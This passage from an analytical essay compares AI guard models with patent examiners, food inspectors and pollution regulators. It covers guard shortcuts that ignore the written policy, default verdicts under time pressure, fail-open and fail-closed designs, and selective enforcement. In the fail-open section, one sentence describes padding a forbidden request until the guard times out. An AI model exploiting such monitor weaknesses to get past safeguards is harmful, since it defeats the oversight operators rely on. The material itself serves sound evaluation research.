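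The reasoning version is a better comparison in this respect. It correctly flagged a violation in about 21 percent of the examples, slightly more than DynaGuard-8B, and still switched its verdict more than twice as often. However, it reasons at length before answering and DynaGuard-8B did not, so the difference may come from the reasoning instead of the training. To isolate the effect of the training, the researchers would have to run the probe on the general model that DynaGuard-8B started from. Overlapping rules may also explain some of the verdicts that did not change, since in a list of fourteen rules, a conversation that broke the deleted one may come close to breaking another.

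DynaGuard's training data suggest a more specific cause. Half of the 80,000 examples in its first training stage came from general collections of harmful and harmless text. The developers gave these examples simple policies, such as "Do not print harmful content", and changed the label "harmful" to "violated". In this half of the data, a guard that judges harm and ignores the policy will usually be right. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar problem to two widely used training sets, in which a surface cue almost always came with the label "harmless". The paper also finds that smaller versions of a guard generally rely more on the cue.

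*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares Llama Guard with Llama 4, a general model from the same family, under the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard often let through targeted insults and profanities, which the policy defines as rude, while Llama 4 flagged them. Training on a fixed list of dangers had apparently left Llama Guard with a standard that the written policy could not change.

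The mismatch is greater when the policy has little to do with danger. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents PolicyGuardBench, a set of about 60,000 cases first released in October 2025. Each case pairs one rule with the record of an AI agent using a website. A typical rule forbids the agent to click "Delete" without a confirmation step. Violations make up 42.4 percent of the cases. Three versions of Llama Guard were right about 42 percent of the time, which is what a guard would score by always answering "violation". A fourth was right about 58 percent of the time, which is what a guard would score by never answering "violation". Each version gave the same answer in nearly every case, so these scores don't measure how well Llama Guard understood the rules.

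Specialised training does not always have this effect. Wen and colleagues trained a general 4-billion-parameter model as a guard on their own cases, and its accuracy rose from 69.0 to 90.1 percent, at 22.5 milliseconds per case. When they left one kind of website out of the training and tested the guard on it, accuracy still averaged 90.8 percent. What the guard learned therefore carries over to new kinds of site, but it may not have learned the rules. Some compliant cases pair a record with a randomly chosen rule for the same kind of site. A guard could get many of these right by checking whether the rule and the record are about the same thing, and that cue would work on a new site too. Since each case has only one rule, the test also doesn't show whether the guard could find the relevant rule in a long list.

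### One image under two policies

Experiments with images give the clearest evidence of how training creates or removes a shortcut. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 265 images under policies that disagree about them. A policy for medical education, for instance, may permit nudity that a policy for families forbids. A guard got credit for a pair of policies only if it blocked the image under the one that forbids it and passed it under the one that permits it.

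One specialised guard, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, had an F1 score of 59.2 percent but got only 3.2 percent of the pairs right. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get 25 percent. A guard can do that much worse than chance only by giving the same answer under both policies nearly every time, so its verdicts depended on the image and hardly at all on the policy. This isn't visible in the F1 score because about half the cases are violations, so a guard that blocked everything would score about 67 percent without getting a single pair right.

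Larger models did better. The general model Qwen2.5-VL got 4.8 percent of pairs right with 7 billion parameters and 27.4 percent with 72 billion. GPT-5.4 got 45.5 percent and Gemini 3 Flash got 50.6 percent. Developers have since released stronger models. But Song and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 72.1 percent with a different training method. They showed it the same image under a policy that allowed it and one that forbade it, and rewarded the model for rating the image as more clearly unsafe under the second. More training examples without this comparison did not help. The average F1 score was 76.9 percent with the comparison and 59.2 percent without it.

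This result makes it unlikely that specialised training by itself erodes a guard's ability to follow a policy. If harmful content breaks the policy in nearly every training example, the guard can label nearly all of them correctly without learning the policy. Matched pairs prevent this because the image alone no longer predicts the answer. *SingGuard* describes the same remedy for guards in general, in which developers change the rules that apply to a piece of content and relabel it under each new version.

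### Order, layout and answer letters

Shuffling the rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy by 7.4 points, even though a rule's place in the list doesn't affect whether a conversation breaks it. Random variation is unlikely to explain the drop, since repeated runs of a smaller DynaGuard on a sample of cases varied by only about a point. The original order must have helped DynaGuard-8B in some way. But shuffling raised the accuracy of the reasoning guard GuardReasoner-3B from 60.7 to 67.1 percent. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B was the steadiest, giving the same verdict after shuffling in 89 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for the ordinary version.

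A model can respond to the content of the rules and still be sensitive to their layout. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had models judge records of AI agents under a strict policy and a lenient one. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32 and 71 percent of the verdicts, depending on the model. Of the 516 verdicts that changed, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should have. The same models also reacted to changes that left the policy's meaning intact. In one test, the researchers moved the exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the front, and human annotators confirmed that the two versions meant the same. One small model, DeepSeek-V3.2, changed about 14 percent of its verdicts after the move, compared with 5 percent when it judged the same case again with no change to the policy.

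In Weng and colleagues' study, the real change altered several times as many verdicts as the empty one, so the models' reactions to the two seem less similar in strength than the paper describes. Still, an operator who tidies up a policy document could unintentionally change a noticeable share of the decisions. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model tested, showed no such effect beyond its usual variation.

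A monitor may even respond to a cue unrelated to the policy or the case, such as the letter that stands for each answer. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), models answered with one letter to flag a text and another to let it pass. In one test, the small general model Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97 percent of the harmless texts, but only 33 percent after the researchers swapped the letters. Most of its apparent strictness came from a bias toward a letter or its position. On a test of ethical judgment, the swap reversed which error Gemma-2-9B made more often. Its false alarms fell from 26 to 4 percent, while its missed violations rose from 6 to 46 percent.

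### Training a guard to cite the rule

The guard developed in *LPG* has to say which rules a conversation breaks. Its verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the violated rules. It was trained on reasoning written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Given the correct answer for each training example, Qwen3-32B first worked out what the user wanted, then picked the relevant rules and checked the conversation against them.

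Writing out all this reasoning would slow a small guard down, so the researchers trained it to use ten "latent tokens" instead, four for the user's intent and six for the policy. At each of these steps, the model feeds its internal state back in as the next input without first turning it into a word. The training pushes these states towards the ones that precede the verdict when the reasoning is written out. The guard takes 748 milliseconds per case on average, compared with 8,383 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B.

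To discourage shortcuts, the researchers gave each training example a newly drawn, shuffled list of rules, so the guard would almost never see the same list twice. They then altered DynaGuard's test set by shuffling half of the policies and deleting the violated rules from 30 percent of the examples with a violation. DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8 percent on the original test to 59.5 percent on the altered one, while the new guard's fell only from 73.9 to 72.2 percent. A version trained on the same data but without the latent reasoning steps scored 68.1 percent on the altered test. Most of the new guard's advantage over DynaGuard-4B on the altered test therefore came from the data and the required citation, and about a third came from the latent reasoning steps.

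The evidence that this guard no longer uses shortcuts is indirect. DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8 percent on the altered test, practically the same as the new guard, even though it did so badly when the researchers deleted single rules. The team does not report how often its own guard changes its verdict after such a deletion. A citation also doesn't prove that the guard used the rule, since it could decide by a cue and then cite the rule that fits best. But a citation gives an operator something to check, unlike a verdict of "unsafe" alone.

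### Loaded words on Wikipedia

General models used such shortcuts before policy-reading guards became common. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium, all now long out of date, on Wikipedia's rule that articles must keep a neutral point of view. The models judged 300 edits, half of which Wikipedia's editors had marked as biased. They were right 58 percent of the time overall, and 64 percent with the best instructions. Giving them the policy text made no significant difference compared with only asking whether the edit was neutral.

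The models did best on edits with a strongly subjective word, such as one that praised a "brilliant demonstration", but they sometimes flagged such words even in neutral edits. For example, GPT-4 flagged one edit for stating an opinion as a fact, when the edit only reported that an advertisement had called Obama a hypocrite. The mistake resembles the surface-word errors that Zhang and colleagues found in a much newer model.

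Each model also leaned toward one answer, and this persisted under different instructions. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83 percent of the edits biased, while Mistral-Medium called too many of them neutral. Two operators who chose different models would therefore have enforced different rules in practice, even with the same written rule.

The score is an imperfect measure of how well the models followed the written policy, because the correct answers came from Wikipedia's editors. The editors are frontline enforcers themselves and settle what counts as neutral through long debates. In another part of the study, GPT-4 rewrote biased edits, and some of its versions arguably followed the written policy more closely than the editors' did. A model can lose points for misreading the policy or for departing from how editors apply it, and the accuracy figure counts both as the same error.

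### Judging people by type

Officials often take their cue from the person they are dealing with. Lipsky's teachers and police officers did this when they began with the known troublemakers. *Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (Maynard-Moody and Musheno, 2003) collects stories from police officers, teachers and rehabilitation counsellors about decisions they had made. These workers constantly weighed the rules against their own beliefs about the people in front of them. The book's part on such decisions, "Moralities over Legalities", opens with a chapter on who is worthy. A client's worthiness is seldom part of an eligibility rule, but it can determine how hard an official looks for a way to help.

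Stories are good evidence of how officials explain their choices, but they can't show how often a person's type outweighs the criteria. They also make it hard to tell a shortcut from disagreement with the rule, since a counsellor who bends a rule for a deserving client may know exactly what it requires and think it wrong.

*Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) compared two models of how judges in two courts decided on bail. One weighed the relevant facts of each case, as due process requires. The other was a simple heuristic based on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had already decided, and it predicted the judges' decisions better in both courts. Dhami calls this reliance on earlier decisions "passing the buck". It resembles the reliance on probation officers' reports that Lipsky saw in juvenile courts.

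Following earlier decisions would be a sensible shortcut if those decisions reflected the facts. In these courts, the earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases. That doesn't prove there was no connection, but it gives little reason to think that following them usually led to the same result as applying the written rule. A defendant's chances may have depended largely on a first decision that nobody later re-examined.

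Dhami's finding does not hold for judges everywhere. *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008) used 639 case files from traffic courts to compare the same kind of heuristic with methods that weigh several facts, and did not find that the heuristic did better. Traffic judges also handle many routine cases, so a heavy caseload alone does not seem to produce the pattern Dhami found.

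Both court studies look for the rule that best fits the decisions, but two quite different ways of thinking can fit the same decisions. The evidence for shortcuts in guard models is more direct, because researchers can delete a rule and rerun the same case.

### When a shortcut is worth taking

A shortcut saves a little time in every case but gives the wrong verdict whenever the cue and the rule disagree. In the LPG tests, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B took about eight seconds longer per case than the ordinary version. If a cue saved those eight seconds but gave the wrong verdict in one case out of a hundred, the operator would save about 13 minutes of computing per mistake. That saving may justify hiding a rude comment whose author can appeal, but it may not justify letting an agent make a payment that nobody can reverse.

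It also matters whether a shortcut misses violations or blocks permitted actions. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a model that checks an agent's actions against a policy before they take effect. When the model had only a checklist made from the policy, it still caught every violation. But it blocked actions 16 percentage points more often than when it had both the policy and the checklist, because the checklist alone didn't show which items were irrelevant to a case. An operator who mainly worries about missed violations could accept this shortcut, as long as someone can release the actions it wrongly blocks.

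An operator can judge such a trade-off only if they know the cue. DynaGuard kept its verdicts after the rule was removed, which its developers had not chosen and its ordinary scores did not reveal. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a deliberate shortcut that can be inspected. Its system compares new content with a store of past cases, and each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label. No language model reads the policy when a new case arrives. When the policy changes, the operator relabels the stored cases it affects, so someone still has to apply the new rule, but only to those cases instead of to everything users post. The method will probably have trouble when cases that look alike need different verdicts, such as a chatbot that promises a refund and one that says it can't.

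## Time pressure and the verdict given when time runs out

An enforcer who doesn't take a shortcut may run out of time before finding an answer and still have to decide the case. The *default verdict* is the decision that applies when the enforcer finds no reason for a different one. A restaurant passes its inspection unless the inspector finds a violation, and an American patent application succeeds unless the examiner finds a reason to reject it. Under such defaults, less time means more approvals, so the extra mistakes are all wrongful approvals.

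### A search with a time limit

Suppose a case contains one violation, and an enforcer who hasn't yet found it has the same chance of finding it in each minute of searching. If λ is the rate of discovery and T is the time available, the chance of finding the violation is 1 − e^(−λT). The rate is higher for a skilled enforcer and lower for a well-hidden violation. When λT is 2, the enforcer has an 86 percent chance of finding the violation. Halving the time lowers λT to 1 and the chance to 63 percent.

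Suppose 40 of 100 applications break a rule and the other 60 comply. One office approves an application unless an official finds a violation. Another refuses an application unless an official finds proof that the applicant qualifies. The same formula gives the chance of finding that proof.

| | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by default, λT = 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Approval by default, λT = 1 | 15 | 0 |
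| Refusal by default, λT = 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Refusal by default, λT = 1 | 0 | 22 |

The same shortage of time makes the first office more lenient and the second harsher. Real officials also misread what they find, which causes some errors in the other direction that the model leaves out. In the model, extra time brings smaller and smaller gains. Doubling λT from 1 to 2 adds 23 percentage points to the chance of finding a violation, but doubling it again adds only 12.

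### Patent examiners before and after a promotion

The US Patent Office cuts the time examiners get per application by 10 to 15 percent with each promotion, on the assumption that better examiners work faster. For an application about simple tools, an examiner gets 19.7 hours at grade 7 and 10.2 at grade 14. For one about artificial intelligence, the hours fall from 45.1 to 23.4. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used these cuts to measure how time pressure affects examiners' decisions.

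The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who cannot state a ground for rejection must grant the patent. Some grounds take much longer to establish than others. An examiner can show that an invention is not new with a single earlier publication that covers it. Showing that it is obvious usually requires finding several publications and explaining why a skilled person would have combined them. An objection that the invention is useless requires no search of earlier work.

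Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million applications that the office had decided by July 2012 and matched them with the grades of about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner's decisions at one grade with that examiner's decisions at other grades, so differences in strictness between examiners don't bias the comparison. Supervisors assign applications within a technical field more or less at random, so promotion is unlikely to bring easier cases.

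The grant rate rose with every promotion. At grade 14 it was 19 percentage points higher than the same examiner's rate at grade 7, or 11 points higher after a separate adjustment for years of experience. The average over all applications was 68 percent. Examiners also seemed to search less. The share of a patent's cited earlier publications that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 points from an average of 55 percent. The share of rejections based on obviousness fell by about 4 points from an average of 45 percent. Owners were about 21 points less likely to renew the resulting patents after four years, which suggests the additional patents were worth less, though they may still have been valid.

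Promotion changes more than an examiner's hours, so Frakes and Wasserman tested several other explanations for the jump in grant rate at each promotion. Examiners growing more lenient with age does not explain it, because the grant rate eventually declined while the examiner stayed at the same grade. Among those who stayed at grade 14 for nine years or more, the rate ended about 7 points below its level on arrival. Higher pay does not explain the jumps either, because pay also rises within a grade.

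Weaker supervision is a more serious alternative explanation. The last two promotions allow examiners to sign off on some or all of their own decisions, which might tempt them to do less work. However, the grant rate also rose at earlier promotions, which did not formally change supervision. Supervisors may have relaxed their checks informally, but examiners who merely wanted to do less work would have had no particular reason to cut back on obviousness rejections. Those rejections take the most time and fell the most, while rejections for lack of usefulness or an unpatentable subject did not fall at all. This pattern is the best evidence that time was the cause.

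The larger estimate of the effect is hard to reconcile with the search model. Halving the search time raises the share of violations that an examiner misses from x² to x, where x is e^(−λT/2), an increase of at most 25 percentage points. A rise of 19 points would therefore require at least 76 percent of applications to deserve refusal, while a rise of 11 points would require at least 43 percent. But examiners also read the application and write letters, and those tasks may take about as long as before. If they take 6 of 20 hours, then cutting the total to 10 hours reduces the search from 14 hours to 4, and the effect can be much larger than the simple model allows.

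### A second opinion from Europe

A higher grant rate would do no harm if the additional patents deserved approval. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) checked this for drug patents by comparing American decisions with those of the European Patent Office on the same inventions. The European office has similar standards but spends much more time and money on each application. Cases in which the American office granted a patent and the European one refused it were about 3.4 times as common as the reverse. Remaining differences in the law may explain some of that imbalance, but it is what one would expect if American examiners mostly err towards approval.

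Drug companies patent a medicine's active ingredient and later often patent secondary features, such as the dosage or how a patient takes it. Active ingredients are easier to check, because examiners can search for a chemical structure directly and the rules for comparing structures are fairly clear. To check a slow-release version of a known drug, an examiner has to search more widely for publications that would have suggested the idea.

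Within a year of a promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that the European office had also allowed fell by 9.7 percentage points, from an average of 86 percent. For active ingredients, the share fell by 2.3 points. That sample was small and the fall could be chance, but the difference between the two groups was statistically clear. In the search model, λ is probably high for active ingredients, so losing time makes little difference. An examiner with λT of 5 would still find 92 percent of violations in half the time.

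Frakes and Wasserman also studied a change in examination time that did not involve promotions. In 2010 the Patent Office gave every examiner two more hours per application, and the European office then agreed with more of the secondary patents they granted. Neither supervision nor pay explains that improvement. The effect of promotion was also weaker when American examiners could consult the European office's search report, as one would expect if another office's search can partly replace their own.

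### Whether more time is worth its cost

In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), the legal scholar Mark Lemley argued against spending more on examination. Companies license or litigate only a minority of patents, so he thought it cheaper to examine all applications lightly and leave the few that matter to the courts. Frakes and Wasserman replied in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, they estimated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million.

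Their case depends heavily on $300 million of that saving, which is predicted to come from examiners with more time needing fewer rounds of letters with each applicant. Frakes and Wasserman had found in other work that examiners close to a deadline often send hasty, poor rejections, which lead to further rounds. The rest of the saving, about $490 million from fewer lawsuits and about $110 million from fewer challenges before the Patent Office's own appeal board, would not quite cover the cost.

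These hasty rejections also suggest that time pressure does not always favour approval. A first rejection does not end the case, so an examiner can send one to meet a deadline and postpone the real decision. Approval is the default only when the examiner has to make a final decision. Still, applicants did not appeal more often against rejections by examiners with less time, so there is little sign that the rushed rejections led to more wrong final refusals.

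The reviewer at Jotwell doubts some of the other assumptions, including whether the office could hire thousands of equally good examiners. But the estimate also leaves out what the public pays when an undeserved patent keeps prices high. Frakes and Wasserman tried to include this for drugs, and calculated that 50 percent more time for one year's secondary applications would bring forward cheaper generics by a total of 16.9 years across all the drugs affected. The gain to patients and insurers would far exceed the cost of the examiners' time. Whether society gains overall depends on how many new drugs would go undeveloped because companies expected to earn less. Lemley's argument is therefore weakest where a wrong approval does its damage long before a court reviews it.

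### Food inspectors near the end of a shift

Food inspectors have a similar default, since they need evidence to cite a violation but not to pass a kitchen. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey. They compared different visits by the same inspector to the same establishment. The average visit lasted about an hour and produced 2.4 citations.

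*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the later version of the paper, measures two effects of the daily schedule. Inspectors cited 3.73 percent fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day. They also cited 5.0 percent fewer when the visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time, based on the length of the previous visit to that establishment.

The two effects seem to have different causes. Visits at risk of running late were 4.3 percent shorter, but inspectors found violations at about the usual pace, so they probably cited fewer because they had less time. After several hours of work, inspectors made shorter visits and also found fewer violations per hour, which suggests fatigue. Ibanez and Toffel found the effect of running late only for less serious violations, such as improper use of gloves. Fatigue reduced citations for both serious and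 less serious violations, though the evidence for serious ones was weaker.

Establishments whose next visit was at risk of running late had averaged 3.1 violations at the previous inspection, compared with 2.3 for the rest, which suggests that inspectors were not saving their cleanest kitchens for last. The evidence for an effect of running late is weaker than the evidence for an effect of hours worked. In the 2017 analysis, the effect of running late was no longer statistically significant once Ibanez and Toffel controlled for the exact hour at which each visit began, perhaps because the hour and the end of the shift are so closely related.

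The schedule's overall effect is also smaller than the best-known number in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. The paper estimates that inspectors could detect 11 percent more violations if managers removed the schedule's effects and also doubled a separate effect, in which inspectors look harder after visiting a place with many violations. The 2017 version estimates that removing the schedule's effects alone would add about 4.5 percent.

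Officials should become harsher under strain when refusal is their easy verdict. Ibanez and Toffel contrast their inspectors with the eight parole judges studied by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), who denied parole more often as they worked through the day's cases, and less often again after a meal. Denying parole leaves a prisoner where he is, just as passing a kitchen leaves it open. The judges' pattern fits the prediction, though a sample of eight is weak evidence.

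### When a guard has milliseconds

A guard model does not get tired, but it can run late, and its deadline is far shorter than an inspector's. *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from the software company Splunk, sets a limit of 50 to 200 milliseconds. A model that writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per second can produce 20 tokens in 200 milliseconds. That is enough for a label and perhaps a rule number, but not for working through a policy with exceptions. Guard models that reason in writing take seconds per case, so they are too slow for this deadline.

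Several guards may also have to share the time limit. An operator might check a message for attempts to override the model's instructions, for personal data and for forbidden topics. If these three checks run one after another, their delays add up, and a limit of 200 milliseconds leaves an average of about 67 milliseconds for each. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineer's essay, recommends running them at the same time, so that the user waits only for the slowest.

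A guard that reasons less to stay within a time limit may miss more violations, as a hurried examiner does. In the *LPG* tests, the ordinary version of Qwen3-4B caught only about a third as many violations as the reasoning version, and missed violations made up more than half of its errors. The two versions also had different training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time. Without much reasoning, other models tend to flag acceptable content instead, as ChatGPT 3.5 did with the Wikipedia edits. An operator therefore has to measure which verdict a particular guard falls back on, whereas the law sets the default for a patent examiner.

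AI monitors differ from human officials when time runs out. An inspector who has to leave early can still write a report on the violations found so far. An AI monitor that reasons before answering has no verdict to give if the program stops it partway. The surrounding software then has to supply a default verdict, which a programmer chose without seeing the case.

A long conversation can cause a different failure. If it exceeds what the guard can read at once, the software may cut off part of the text. The guard then gives a normal verdict on the rest and cannot detect a violation in the missing part. The software registers no error, so no emergency rule takes effect. The missing text is approved by default, and the approval looks like an ordinary one.

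### Fail open and fail closed

A system *fails open* if it lets a request through when the guard gives no usable verdict, and *fails closed* if it blocks the request. These are the machine equivalents of approval by default and refusal by default. A guard can fail to give a usable verdict because, for example, it misses a deadline, crashes, reaches a limit on how many requests it accepts, or answers in a format that the software cannot read.

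Published software differs in whether it allows or blocks a request by default when a check fails. Mend's *Error handling* describes a library for adding guards to applications that fails open. If a guard fails to run, the library does not count this as a violation and the request can continue, unless the developer chooses a strict setting. The gateway in penserai's *LLM guardrails* fails closed, denying an action after a timeout, an unreadable answer or a refusal by an overloaded provider. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* describes a plugin that sends messages to an outside scanning service and also fails closed by default. The guide lists failing closed as high security with lower availability, and failing open as the reverse.

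These projects also differ in whether anyone can tell later what happened. Mend's library marks the result to show that the guard did not run, and penserai's gateway counts such failures. In a smaller project, lcheeyon's *Guardrails*, the checking function returns "safe" after any error or timeout, the same answer it gives for a message that the guard has read and cleared. If nothing else records the error, anyone who later studies the decisions to learn which rule the system applied will count unread messages as approved.

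Such documents describe what the software does when a guard times out, but not how often that happens. There are few published measurements of how often guards time out in service, or of how many violations pass when they do. According to tianpan.co, the problem gets worse under heavy traffic because operators usually give the guard only a fraction of the main model's computing power. The guard then reaches its limit first and begins to time out, and the system falls back on a default that perhaps nobody deliberately chose.

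Either default can cause many errors when that happens. Suppose 10,000 requests arrive during a rush, 200 of them break the policy, and the guard times out on a fifth of all requests. If it catches 90 percent of the violations it has time to judge, it misses the other 16. A system that fails open lets another 40 through unchecked. A system that fails closed stops those 40 but also blocks 1,960 harmless requests. Splunk recommends choosing the default by severity, so that a check for personal data fails closed and a check on tone fails open.

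This calculation assumes that timeouts happen at random, but long and complicated requests take longer to judge and are more likely to hit the limit. A user who discovers that a system fails open can pad a forbidden request until the guard runs out of time. A system that fails closed would block the padded request, but it would also block legitimate requests with long documents when they time out.

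## Selective enforcement: which cases and which rules get attention

Enforcers who are short of time can hurry through every case, as the patent examiners did after a promotion, or check some things carefully and leave others alone. A pollution inspector might visit one factory and skip its neighbour. The rule stays in force for both, since the skipped factory may get a visit next year. An agency might also act on serious spills and ignore minor ones everywhere, which means part of the written rule is no longer enforced.

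### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested whether more inspections would reduce pollution in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In the year before the experiment, the state's regulator visited the average factory in the study about 1.2 times, and about 40 percent of the factories got fewer visits than the rules prescribed. From August 2009 the regulator doubled the inspection rate for 480 of the 960 factories, chosen at random. It also had to assign the extra visits at random, so inspectors could not choose where to go.

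The extra inspections changed little. At the end of the experiment, about 61 percent of pollution readings at comparison factories were within the legal limit. The share was 3.7 percentage points higher at factories with extra inspections, according to the study's *Supplement* (2018), but that difference could be due to chance. The shares of readings below twice and five times the limit did not rise measurably. Any improvement therefore came mostly from factories close to the limit, while the worst polluters kept polluting about as much as before.

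According to the description of Duflo and colleagues' *Replication Data*, factories with extra inspections were twice as likely to receive a citation but no more likely to receive a penalty. The regulator could order a factory to close or have its water and electricity cut off, but in practice it often tolerated pollution well above the written limit. At any given point in its dealings with a factory, it took no further action about 85 percent of the time if the last reading was within the limit, and about 70 percent of the time if the reading was more than five times the limit.

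The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from the extra, random visits, and they followed up all reports in the same way. The random visits led to few penalties because they found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose.

Pursuing a violator also took up much of the regulator's capacity. Inspectors visited one factory in September 2008, and the regulator ordered it to close the following January. The factory installed new equipment, but two more inspections led to a second closure order in May. It then changed its production process, passed a fourth inspection and got permission to reopen in June. To get results from an inspection, a regulator may need to keep enough staff free for follow-up visits, of which this factory required three.

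### Why the regulator concentrates its visits

Duflo and colleagues built a model to estimate how much the regulator's own choices achieved. In the model, each factory decides whether to run pollution-control equipment by comparing the cost with the penalties it expects, which depend on how often inspectors come and how much it pollutes. The regulator has a fixed number of inspections and a rough signal of how dirty each factory is, and it assigns the inspections to reduce total pollution as much as possible.

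A hypothetical example shows why a regulator may do better by concentrating its inspections on a few factories. Suppose running pollution-control equipment costs a factory $2,000 a year, and each inspection costs a heavy polluter $1,000 in expected penalties but a light polluter only $100. Three inspections a year will persuade a heavy polluter to run the equipment, but even ten will not persuade a light one. If there are four heavy polluters and eight light ones, inspecting every factory once a year will persuade none of them. With the same twelve inspections, the regulator could inspect each heavy polluter three times and get all four to run the equipment.

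In Gujarat, half of the factories received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. The estimate depends on their model, including its assumption that the regulator was trying to reduce pollution. But the random inspections in their experiment did find fewer extreme violators, which supports the direction of the estimate.

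The regulator managed this with poor information, though its inspectors knew somewhat more than their recent measurements showed. After the experiment, the researchers took their own pollution readings and did not share them with the regulator. Over the next year, factories with readings of at least five times the limit received about 0.7 more visits than compliant ones, while the average factory received 1.4 visits. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the regulator's own latest readings, so inspectors must have had other information. Even so, the model predicts that better monitoring technology would greatly increase the reduction in pollution.

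Poor information can lead a regulator to concentrate its visits on a few factories. The *Supplement* simulates regulators that can observe 15, 30 or 60 percent of the otherwise unexplained variation in pollution. At 15 percent, the best strategy is to target the few factories that look dirtiest, because a moderately bad signal means little. A better-informed regulator can trust moderate signals, so it visits a wider range of factories, including some that could clean up cheaply. An agency that keeps returning to the same few offenders may therefore be making the best use of the information it has, while missing many others.

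Inspecting the most suspicious case may change nothing, so inspectors can sometimes do more good elsewhere. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* used machine learning to predict where inspections by OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, would prevent the most injuries. Sending inspectors to those workplaces could avert 66 percent more injuries at inspected sites without raising costs. This estimate is based on past data, and OSHA would have to try the new targeting to confirm it.

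### When an agency neglects whole rules

England's Environment Agency receives over 100,000 incident reports a year. It assesses every report but focuses on those that pose the greatest risk, according to *How the Environment Agency responds to pollution incidents* (2022) by Defra, the environment ministry. It places incidents in four categories, with 1 the most serious. In 2021 managers told staff that the agency would "reduce our response" to "unfunded low- and no-impact environmental incidents", according to Unearthed (2024), Greenpeace's investigative news site. The agency stopped routinely investigating reports in categories 3 and 4, so a polluter whose spills stayed in those categories had much less reason to expect an investigation.

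Such a policy depends on sorting the reports correctly before anyone visits. The agency told Unearthed that it might not immediately attend a major incident if staff had first assessed it as less serious and upgraded it later. An agency may also receive less information if people stop reporting spills that nobody investigates.

The neglect was partly reversible. In *Our response to media coverage on incident attendance* (2025), the Environment Agency announced 500 additional staff and said it was attending more of the minor incidents involving water companies. It had made over 4,600 inspections of water companies in 2024/25 and expected to make 10,000 the next year. This suggests that a staff shortage had caused much of the neglect, though public anger about sewage had also made the issue a higher political priority.

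*Policy triage* is an overloaded agency's choice to implement some of its policies fully and others partly, late or not at all. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025) develop the concept in *Bureaucratic Overload and Organizational Policy Triage*, a chapter of their book *Triage Bureaucracy*. They judge the level of triage by how often an agency makes such choices and how much it gives up. Levels range from occasionally delaying a task to regularly abandoning important duties.

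Which policies an agency neglects depends on what it is trying to protect. It may favour policies with the largest effects, or simple tasks that it can finish quickly. It may put older policies first if it fears legal trouble, or new or prominent ones if politicians press it to. Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach (2024), in *Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage*, use the American Acid Rain Program to study how a new policy can draw resources away from old ones. Officials may therefore enforce a rule less, even though no one has amended it, because legislators have given them another to enforce.

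### What makes an agency vulnerable to overload

Knill and colleagues studied environmental and social policy in Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and the United Kingdom. The *Conclusion* (2025) of their book reports that the average stock of environmental policies grew by 662 percent between 1976 and 2020, while social policy, already well developed in 1976, grew by 28.3 percent. A policy here means one instrument applied to one target, such as a ban on a particular emission (Zink, Knill and Steinebach, 2024, *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage*). Over the same period, administrative resources at best stagnated and in many cases declined.

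Politicians can win votes by passing a new rule, but voters seldom notice who paid for its enforcement. Knill and colleagues argue that an agency is therefore vulnerable when national politicians can blame somebody else for poor enforcement, for example because they left it to local government. It is also vulnerable if it has no effective way to ask for more money and staff. Committed staff can make up for part of the shortage by working longer hours or finding better procedures.

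The book's appendix, *Overview of the Empirical Evidence* (2026), rates 38 organisations on these factors and on their level of triage. Counts of its entries show a very regular pattern.

| How easily national politicians can avoid blame | Low triage | Medium triage | High triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (13 organisations) | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| To some extent (7 organisations) | 0 | 7 | 0 |
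| Easily (18 organisations) | 0 | 6 | 12 |

The ratings also suggest that staff commitment limits the damage of overload without preventing it. Sixteen organisations did worst on both blame and access to resources. Four, all in Italy, made a strong effort to compensate and kept triage at a medium level. Triage was high in five of the seven that made a moderate effort and in all five that made little effort. None of the sixteen had low triage.

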